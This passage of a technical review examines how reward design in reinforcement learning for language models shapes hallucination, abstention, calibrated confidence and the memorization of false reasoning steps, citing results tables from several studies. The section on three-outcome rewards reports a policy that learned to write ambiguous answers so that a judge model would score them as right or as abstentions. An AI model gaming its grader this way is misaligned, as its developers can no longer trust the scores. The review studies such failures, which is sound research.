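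| Unanswerable share of training questions | Abstained, no prior SFT | Accuracy, no prior SFT | Abstained, after SFT | Accuracy, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

When the training data contained no unanswerable questions, both agents almost never abstained, although about half of their answers were wrong. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent without prior fine-tuning declined to answer more than half of the test questions. Its wrong answers fell from 52.3% to 17.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell by more than a third. The agent with prior fine-tuning still answered nearly every question. The 10% share used in the mathematics experiment could therefore produce very different results in a model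 with a different training history.

### Confidence during training

Even when a model never abstains, users can spot likely errors if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied how correctness-based GRPO affects this. They trained Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning switched off, on the DeepScaleR problems for about 120 steps with eight rollouts per question. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its own responses. During training, they tested the model on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

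High confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't keep up. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts responses into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more responses. Ma and colleagues added a second measure, positive calibration error (PCE), which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

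| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| PCE, from token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE, from token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |

On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. Ma and colleagues treat the rise in PCE as the evidence of damage, because ECE can fall just because accuracy improves. But by the paper's definitions, PCE leaves out some of the terms that make up ECE, so it can never exceed ECE, yet the reported PCE is larger after training. They may have averaged PCE over only the overconfident bins. The rise would then mean that responses in those bins became more overconfident on average, but not necessarily that overconfidence increased across all responses.

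The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When the model had to state its confidence, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. On the mathematics benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. But it rose on three code-generation benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. The training made the model more confident but did not always make its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

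Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model's correct responses tend to be its more confident ones, making them more likely raises its average confidence. But an overconfident model must become less confident to be calibrated. They prove that in this situation the directions of improvement for accuracy and calibration conflict.

They also claim that, unless training rewards variety, an optimal policy must put all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the optimal ones. Under a correctness-only reward, a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses also earns 1 every time, so it is optimal too.

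Their remedy keeps the correctness reward for the answer and adds a separate reward for confidence. The model states its confidence after each answer, and the tokens that state it receive their own advantage, based on how close the stated value is to the measured accuracy. This reduced ECE for stated confidence from 0.372 with ordinary GRPO to 0.128, without lowering accuracy. Rewarding correct answers is thus compatible with calibrated confidence, as long as another part of the training addresses confidence directly.

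### When the same kind of reward reduces hallucination

*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the hallucination tax. For search agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average hallucination rate across seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 29.88% with the original model to 17.63% after GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The paper's own method, in which the agent can also request feedback on its search, lowered the rate further, to 12.60%.

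GRPO's rate was lower on every benchmark. It fell most on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 36.6% to 11.0%, the only benchmark that Liu, Jin and colleagues class as in-domain. The average across the other six fell from 28.8% to 18.7%, and familiarity with one benchmark's questions cannot explain most of that benefit.

Retrieval is one of several differences in the experiment that could explain the opposite result. A mathematics model that lacks a necessary fact can only invent it or abstain, but a search agent can look it up. When correct answers depend on finding the right page, rewarding correctness also reinforces better searching, so the agent has less need to invent facts.

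All seven benchmarks also consist of questions with reference answers, so none of them tests whether an agent declines a question that has no answer. The prompt asked for a word, phrase or number as the final answer and did not offer abstention as an option. An agent that already answers almost every question can't abstain much less, so if a smaller share of its answers are wrong, it makes fewer errors overall. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the test questions had no right answers, so better accuracy could not offset the extra attempts.

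Liu, Jin and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that the retrieved evidence does not support, so their hallucination rate measures faithfulness to the retrieved text, not factual accuracy. After GRPO, about half of the agent's answers did not exactly match the reference answer, yet only 17.63% counted as hallucinated. Some of the mismatches were probably correct answers worded differently, but the gap is too large to treat the hallucination rate as an error rate.

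The fall may not be due to GRPO alone either. In the paper's main comparison, the GRPO model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 17,000 search trajectories in which a stronger model had corrected the agent's mistakes. That stage raised the share of exact matches from 38.1% to 40.8%, and GRPO then raised it to 49.7%. The paper compares hallucination in the original model and the GRPO model, but gives no figure for the stage in between.

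Rewarding only correct answers can raise or lower the rate of wrong answers, even when the questions and the definition of a wrong answer are the same. Gao and colleagues applied correctness-only GRPO to two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Abstention fell to zero in both, but wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rose from 44.5% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, Llama had abstained on only 6.0% of the questions, so its gain in accuracy more than offset any wrong answers from the few extra questions it attempted. Qwen had abstained on 32.5%, and most of those abstentions became wrong answers.

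## What changes when a wrong answer costs more than abstaining

Researchers can measure how much the reward matters by changing only the scores and keeping the starting model, the questions and the algorithm fixed. Several experiments come close to this by replacing the correctness-only reward with a three-outcome reward, which usually scores an abstention below a right answer and above a wrong one.

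### The same training with two rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The first is equivalent to a correctness-only reward, because GRPO turns scores of 1 and −1 into the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. For each model, the comparison kept the starting point, data and algorithm fixed and changed only how abstentions were scored.

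The table gives the percentages of CRAG test questions that each model got right, got wrong and declined, in that order.

| | Before training | Correctness-only | +1, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with web pages | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Qwen, with web pages | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Llama, without | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
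| Qwen, without | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

The correctness-only reward almost eliminated abstention in all four rows, and wrong answers rose in three of them. Models trained with the three-outcome reward gave less than half as many wrong answers as those trained with the correctness-only reward, but their share of right answers was 3 to 10 percentage points lower. The difference in wrong answers was greatest on a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly. On these questions, Llama got nearly everything wrong after correctness-only training, but after three-outcome training it declined to answer 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong.

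Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward while keeping the other two scores fixed. With web pages available, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions when an abstention scored −0.5 and on 33.7% when it scored 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, and right answers from 57.7% to 50.5%.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns a. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 25% for a = −0.5, 50% for a = 0 and 65% for a = 0.3.

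In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested these values on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with GRPO. All runs for a given model used the same starting point and data, but each run lasted about 24 hours, so the number of updates may have varied. The table again shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

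| Abstention reward | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. At that reward, answering is at least as good as abstaining if the answer has a 25% chance of being right, and a random choice among four options meets that threshold. When the reward was 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen, which was more accurate to begin with, became more careful but still answered most of the questions.

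The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance alone could move these percentages by up to about 10 points. At a reward of 0, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers than at −0.5, but about as many as before training, and its right answers had fallen by nearly 10 points. Only the reward of 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers from their level before training.

The starting model can matter more than the reward. On Hendrycks MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then repeated the training with the same reward, starting from a version of Granite trained with SFT to say "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong. This version abstained on 81.2% of the problems.

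### How abstention takes over

Granite learned to abstain on every question, a failure called abstention collapse. Gao and colleagues trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

In a group with six wrong answers, which earn −1, and two abstentions, which earn 0, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73. If abstentions instead earn −0.9, barely more than wrong answers, the mean becomes −0.975 and each abstention is only 0.075 above it. But the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.043, and dividing by it gives about +1.73 again. In these groups, any abstention reward above −1 gives abstentions the same advantage, so it pushes the policy towards abstaining equally strongly.

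Gao and colleagues sampled a group of eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions. Among the groups that could affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. A policy can therefore learn to abstain before it has had much chance to find right answers. Once every rollout abstains, all advantages are zero, so the reward cannot reverse the change. Under the +1, 0, −1 reward, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention with a batch size of 64. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy.

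Training can favor abstention even when the group contains a right answer. Under the same reward, a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions has a mean of −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of about +0.71. Wei and colleagues write that groups with at least one right answer penalize abstention, but this holds only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

The size of the abstention reward does matter in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which may explain why Jha and colleagues could change their models' behaviour by adjusting it. Their models had only four options to guess from, so many groups probably contained all three outcomes. In a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, abstaining has a negative advantage when its reward is 0 and a positive one when its reward is 0.3.

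Adjusting the reward in these groups also moves the mean against which GRPO compares every rollout. *TIAR* (2026) tested an abstention reward of 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the model's estimated chance of success, so abstaining earned more on harder questions. The higher reward raised the group mean on those questions and reduced the advantage of right answers. Compared with a fixed reward of 0, accuracy fell by 0.76%, while the F1 score for abstention, which combines precision and recall, rose by only 0.15%.

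Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a model answer too readily. Che and colleagues analysed a simple policy under an error penalty that should make it answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. With GRPO, the threshold settled at 50%. If, for example, the policy abstains in seven rollouts and answers in one, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong answer has −2.65, whatever the penalty. So on average, answering becomes more likely whenever the policy's answers are right more than half the time.

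A three-outcome reward does not always lead to collapse. Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64 and avoided it when a language model judged the answers. When they switched to a rule-based check with the same intended scores, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. The check probably rejected right answers with unexpected wording, which would have created more groups with no answer marked right.

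### KARL's two-stage training

Gao and colleagues designed their method, KARL, to prevent collapse by making the reward depend on the group of rollouts. If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

After normalization, the first case is the same as a correctness-only reward. The second case gives abstentions the same advantage as the ordinary three-outcome reward, +1.73 in the group with six wrong answers, so the KARL reward cannot stop these groups from pushing the policy towards abstention. The first of two training stages limits this effect by using a correctness-only reward on a random half of the questions. On those questions, groups without a right answer produce no update, so abstention spreads more slowly while the model gets better at answering. In the second stage,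 all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

For the comparisons below, Gao and colleagues trained each model on the same 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. They used GRPO for all three rewards but searched over batch sizes, so batch size may differ between models. The figures are the percentages of Natural Questions questions that each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

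| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Correctness-only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL recovers many of the right answers lost under the fixed three-outcome reward, but it also brings back wrong ones. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, Llama's net score rises from 23.4 under the fixed reward to 26.0 under KARL, while Qwen's falls from 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models using a reliability score from earlier work. Avoiding errors counts for less in that score when a model attempts fewer questions. Qwen declined 83% of questions under the fixed reward, so its reliability score was 26.0, compared with 51.3 under KARL.

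Their ablations support the stage-based explanation. Without the correctness-only questions in the first stage, Llama declined 50.0% of questions and got 36.0% right, close to its results with the fixed reward. When the whole first stage used the correctness-only reward, abstention disappeared, and the second stage could not restore it because the model no longer sampled any abstentions. KARL also failed when the training set contained questions that Llama could already answer about 90% of the time. Llama then declined only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

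A three-outcome reward also gives the policy a new way to hack the reward. Gao and colleagues found that when a single judge model sorted responses into right, wrong and abstained, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as right if it contained the answer and as an abstention otherwise. They avoided this by first detecting phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the other responses to the judge.

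### Training for a stated target

A fixed penalty for wrong answers builds one level of caution into a model, but different uses call for different levels. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi and colleagues describe Reinforced Hesitation, a method that gives right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −λ. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. They trained separate models for different penalties and argue that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

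He, He and colleagues (2026) dispute this limit in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained one model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a target p given in the prompt, such as 0.8. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), so the penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained a model with this reward and GRPO, but it ignored the target. He and colleagues attribute this to the same division that makes a reward of −0.9 as good as 0. It makes the advantages identical for every target in groups with two reward values, and groups with all three outcomes were rare in their training.

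Their method subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 9 can have more effect than a penalty of 1. High targets can then also dominate training, so they multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ. This does not change which action is best for a given target, because it scales every outcome equally. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, so high targets have a strong effect at first and a weaker one later.

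With Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 0.9 target. Models trained with correctness-only rewards, the fixed TruthRL reward or the earlier method barely responded to the target. This comparison changes both the reward and the treatment of advantages, but an ablation isolates the effect of the division. When He and colleagues restored the division and kept the rest of their method, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. Removing the division alone was not enough, because the model's behavior also failed to vary with the target when b stayed at 1 throughout.

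Stating a penalty in the prompt may have little effect on a model without suitable training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one evaluation in which abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, and another in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

Even the trained model was overconfident about obscure facts. He et al. scored models by adding 1 − p for a right answer, subtracting p for a wrong one and giving 0 for an abstention, averaged over targets p from 0 to 0.9. On SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from −0.213 after correctness-only training to −0.107, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

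### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, leaving someone else to decide whether to use the answer. Damani and colleagues train for this with RLCR, which they propose in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of the error in a stated probability.

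If the true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, for example, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it states 0.6 and 0.40 when it states 1. When q = p, the expected total reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right.

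Other scoring rules that favour honest probabilities can fail when combined with a reward for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, explains why the logarithmic score fails, which is that it has no lower bound. A model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns a total reward of 0. Giving an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, and stating that confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.31. In a toy task from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training with the logarithmic score led to this strategy, with perfect calibration but 0% accuracy, which shows that good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Training with the Brier score led to 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

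Rewarding stated confidence also avoids abstention collapse, because the model answers in every rollout. Che and colleagues recommend this approach for that reason. They also advise dropping the division by the standard deviation, because dividing by it slightly distorts the incentive to be honest.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, question whether stated confidence is reliable, because they found that models trained with RLCR often stated different confidences for answers with the same meaning. Their method, CSR, measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If all the answers agree, the confidence is 1, and if they are split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.5. In addition to the reward for correctness, CSR gives right rollouts more reward when they agree with other rollouts, and wrong ones more when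 they disagree.

Yu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The results below are for held-out questions from the same dataset, in the order correctness-only training, RLCR, CSR. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.8% / 28.2% / 27.0% | 0.257 / 0.176 / 0.098 | 0.809 / 0.692 / 0.913 |
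| Qwen | 25.5% / 21.0% / 24.4% | 0.301 / 0.237 / 0.115 | 0.837 / 0.753 / 0.926 |
| Mistral | 30.7% / 30.4% / 29.8% | 0.253 / 0.212 / 0.097 | 0.794 / 0.672 / 0.871 |

CSR improved both measures of confidence with a small loss of accuracy. The figures for RLCR are harder to compare because they are based on stated confidence, while those for the other two methods are based on agreement between repeated answers. None of these methods stops the model from giving wrong answers. Someone who asks CSR's model a question once would see a single answer, with no sign of whether repeated attempts would produce the same one. To reduce hallucinations, the developer would have to sample several answers and withhold those with low agreement.

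He and colleagues tested this kind of filtering with RLCR by keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached the target. They used the same score as for their own method, but averaged it over all test examples. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.167 after correctness-only training, 0.235 with RLCR and 0.214 with their method. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.195, 0.236 and 0.261, respectively. Training a model to report confidence can therefore work about as well as training it to abstain.

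### Better answers or fewer answers?

Changing the reward clearly changes how often the models attempt an answer. It is less clear whether they also get better at answering, because accuracy on attempted questions rises if they just decline the questions they know least about. The next table compares the correctness-only reward with the fixed +1, 0, −1 reward. The results from Wei and colleagues are for CRAG with web pages, and those from Gao and colleagues are for Natural Questions. The last column divides the fall in right answers by the rise in abstentions.

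| | Attempt rate | Accuracy when attempting | Right answers lost per 100 extra abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama | 99.8% → 76.0% | 60.4% → 74.5% | 16 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen | 99.0% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 74.4% | 11 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 100% → 46.4% | 56.3% → 75.2% | 40 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | 100% → 17.0% | 37.0% → 70.0% | 30 |

Accuracy when attempting rises in every row. If the extra abstentions had fallen on questions at random, the models would have lost right answers in proportion to their original accuracy, or about 60, 54, 56 and 37 for every 100 extra abstentions. All four lost fewer than that, but Gao and colleagues' Qwen lost only slightly fewer. Wei and colleagues let their models read web pages and reason at length, while Gao and colleagues had theirs answer directly in at most 64 tokens. Either difference might affect how well a model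 picks out the questions it would get wrong.

Training with the penalty changed which questions the models declined but had almost no effect on how many they could answer. He and colleagues measured this ability by setting the target to 0, which required the models to answer every question. The 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after correctness-only training, and the 30-billion-parameter model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%.

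## False statements inside reasoning that earns a reward

An outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a right answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Training on questions the model answers correctly could therefore teach it falsehoods.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model suggests that Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. It then takes both claims back and answers correctly, so the update also reinforces the tokens that put Everest in Arizona.

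The paper contrasts guessing at Everest's location with counting the letter r in "raspberry". A model that miscounts, notices the mistake and reads the word again has used a method that will help with other words. Guessing is less useful for Everest's location, because the model has to recall that fact and cannot work it out.

### How outcome rewards treat wrong steps

Solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for a set of training problems and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. An outcome reward would have reinforced all of these wrong steps. It would also have penalized the correct steps in solutions with wrong answers, where 49.9% of the steps were correct. The share of false statements can be higher on factual questions. Atmakuru and Goyal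 took 200 rollouts with correct answers from each of their models on each of two datasets and found that between 27% and 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a falsehood.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that outcome rewards still favour correct reasoning on average, assuming that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to end in a right answer. In the ideal case, correct reasoning always leads to a right answer and incorrect reasoning never does. If a share p of the rollouts then reason correctly, the average advantage approaches √((1 − p)/p) for correct reasoning and −√(p/(1 − p)) for incorrect reasoning. For p = 0.2, these limits are +2 and −0.5.

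The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail when a mistaken belief happens to produce the right answer. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model that reads images was asked about two pairs of magnets. It picked the right option after describing one pair as attracting, although the picture showed two south poles facing each other. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) adds that training can settle on a poor solution if the starting model is too weak to reach right answers often enough through correct steps.

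The assumption also suits derivations better than factual recall. A wrong step in a proof usually spoils the result, but a false aside about Everest's location may have no effect on the answer. The reward then has no net effect on such asides on average, since it reinforces them in rollouts with correct answers and discourages them in the rest. Even so, the model might learn to repeat a particular falsehood that it happens to write in a rewarded rollout.

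### Tracking falsehoods through training

Atmakuru and Goyal tested this with six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from the Olmo family. They applied GRPO to each model on two datasets, training on 3,609 questions from each and holding out 1,000. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, so they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, whose questions are about particular stories and articles, they started from pretrained models, trained them further on the texts, and applied SFT before GRPO. Each QuALITY question came with only the title and author of its text, so the models had to answer from memory.

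For each training question on which some but not all of the eight rollouts were correct, Atmakuru and Goyal picked a correct rollout at random and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in it. GPT-4.1-mini then turned the falsehood into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is located, with the falsehood and three other plausible answers as options. A model that chose the falsehood counted as recalling it.

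The memorization score of a falsehood is

average recall at later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before the model wrote it

where the checkpoints are eight copies of the model saved at equal intervals during training, plus the starting model. On QuALITY, for example, Qwen3-4B chose the falsehoods 69.8% of the time before the relevant update and 75.7% of the time afterwards, a score of 5.85 points.

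The score was positive for all six models on both datasets and averaged 4.83 points. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal also scored falsehoods from the models' answers to questions held out of training, and these averaged 0.17 points.

The models already favoured many of the falsehoods before the update, choosing them between 35% and 80% of the time, when random choice among four options would give 25%. The update therefore strengthened existing errors more often than it created new ones. In the QuALITY questions that the researchers checked by hand, the options never included the truth, so the model was choosing between falsehoods. The truth was an option in 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions they checked. After one pass through the training data, the model's choices of the truth on those 39 questions fell from 27 to 15, and its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. In this small sample,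 falsehoods displaced facts that the model had been able to pick out.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a falsehood from a list does not mean the model would state it in a free-form answer. As a closer proxy, they tracked the probability the model gave the false statement after the original question. After the update, this probability rose sharply for falsehoods in rewarded rollouts, with no comparable rise for held-out ones. Neither measure shows how often users would see these falsehoods.

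### Reward or exposure?

The held-out falsehoods are a weak control for the reward because the model never trained on those questions. The difference of 4.66 points could come from the reward or from training on text that contains the falsehood. Atmakuru and Goyal helped separate these explanations by repeating the analysis with falsehoods from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. These rollouts have a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group is right. The table gives the average memorization score across the six models.

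| Source of the falsehoods | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts with a right answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Training rollouts with a wrong answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |
| Held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 |

Recall rose after right answers and stayed about the same or fell after wrong ones. If exposure alone caused the memorization, the first two rows would be similar, so the direction of the update matters. But the two sets of falsehoods may differ in other ways. A falsehood in a wrong rollout is more likely to have led to the wrong answer, so reinforcing the right answer could also weaken the falsehood.

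The result also doesn't show that reward-based training is worse than imitation. SFT on the same correct rollouts would raise the probability of the same false sentences, though the experiment doesn't include such a run for comparison. The reward adds selection by determining which of its own texts the model learns from.

Part of the rise in recall is unrelated to the particular falsehood. The paper's appendix, which gives recall at every checkpoint, shows that during the first pass through QuALITY, average recall rose by about 11.3 points for falsehoods from rewarded rollouts and about 7.5 points for held-out ones. On TriviaQA, the increases were 4.4 and 2.1 points. Atmakuru and Goyal attribute the held-out rise to a general sharpening of the model's probabilities early in training. The memorization score largely excludes this sharpening because the score is measured from the point at which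 each falsehood appeared, but a user of the trained model would be exposed to both sharpening and memorization.

Over two passes through the data, accuracy on the held-out questions also rose, by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. A developer who tracked only test accuracy would see this improvement but miss that the models had become more likely to repeat some of their own errors.

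### Retractions, hard questions and the KL penalty

Retracting a false statement did not stop models from memorizing it. On TriviaQA, the average score was about 3.9 for falsehoods that the model let stand and 3.8 for those it retracted, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. This fits the way GRPO assigns credit. The update raises the probability of both the false sentence and the later correction, and the second change does not cancel the first. However, GPT-4.1-mini made some errors in labelling which claims were retracted. One of the researchers checked 200 claims and found that it had correctly labelled 87% of the retracted ones and 91% of the others.

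Memorization was generally strongest on the hardest training questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because GRPO gives correct rollouts larger advantages when they are rare. But the model may also have weaker beliefs about the facts in hard questions, and those beliefs would be easier to change.

The researchers also replaced one option in each question with "None of the above". After the update, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average, and the largest model chose it 17.6 points less often on QuALITY. When the falsehoods came from wrong rollouts, the models chose it about 8 points more often. Correctness-only rewards can therefore reduce abstention both by making "I don't know" less likely in general and by strengthening particular false beliefs that compete with it.

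Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient 40 times as large, so a stronger penalty might still help. Replacing GRPO with PPO made little difference. Most of the memorized falsehoods also remained after a second pass over the training questions.

### Learning from pictures that are not there

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* that rewarding baseless reasoning does not always make a model worse. They used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on about 2,100 geometry problems. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or with a diagram from another problem. In another run they removed the text that stated the conditions and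 the question. The reward still depended on the final answer, so a rollout could earn it after describing a figure that the model had never seen.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual mathematics, with the pictures and text intact at test time.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
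| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Wrong images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training without the right images produced about half of the normal gain for the smaller model and most or all of it for the larger one. Training with wrong images beat normal training by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to show that wrong images are better. Training on two other datasets with blank images also improved both models.

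Zhang and colleagues think that some rewarded rollouts contain sound textual reasoning despite the invented visual details, and that the model learns from this reasoning. When tested on problems with missing information, models trained on such problems did not clearly outperform normally trained ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that training did not teach the models to copy the invented content.

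This supports one part of the account, the claim that an outcome reward can reinforce rollouts built on things the model made up, but whether this causes harm is less clear. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether the models remembered any false statements. Also, an invented angle in one diagram is not a claim about the world that could mislead the model on another problem, whereas a false location for Everest could cause errors in every later answer that uses it. Accuracy can therefore rise even as particular falsehoods become more firmly fixed in the model.

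### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025) make the broader claim that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning significantly increases hallucination. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (first circulated as *The Hallucination Dilemma*), uses three benchmarks to compare ordinary models with models trained for long reasoning. On TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, a judge model decides whether the answers are truthful. On the part of HaluEval they used, the tested model has to choose the correct answer from two. The table gives the percentage judged truthful or correct, with the ordinary model first.

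| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 / 45.2 | 70.6 / 51.8 | 59.1 / 51.1 |
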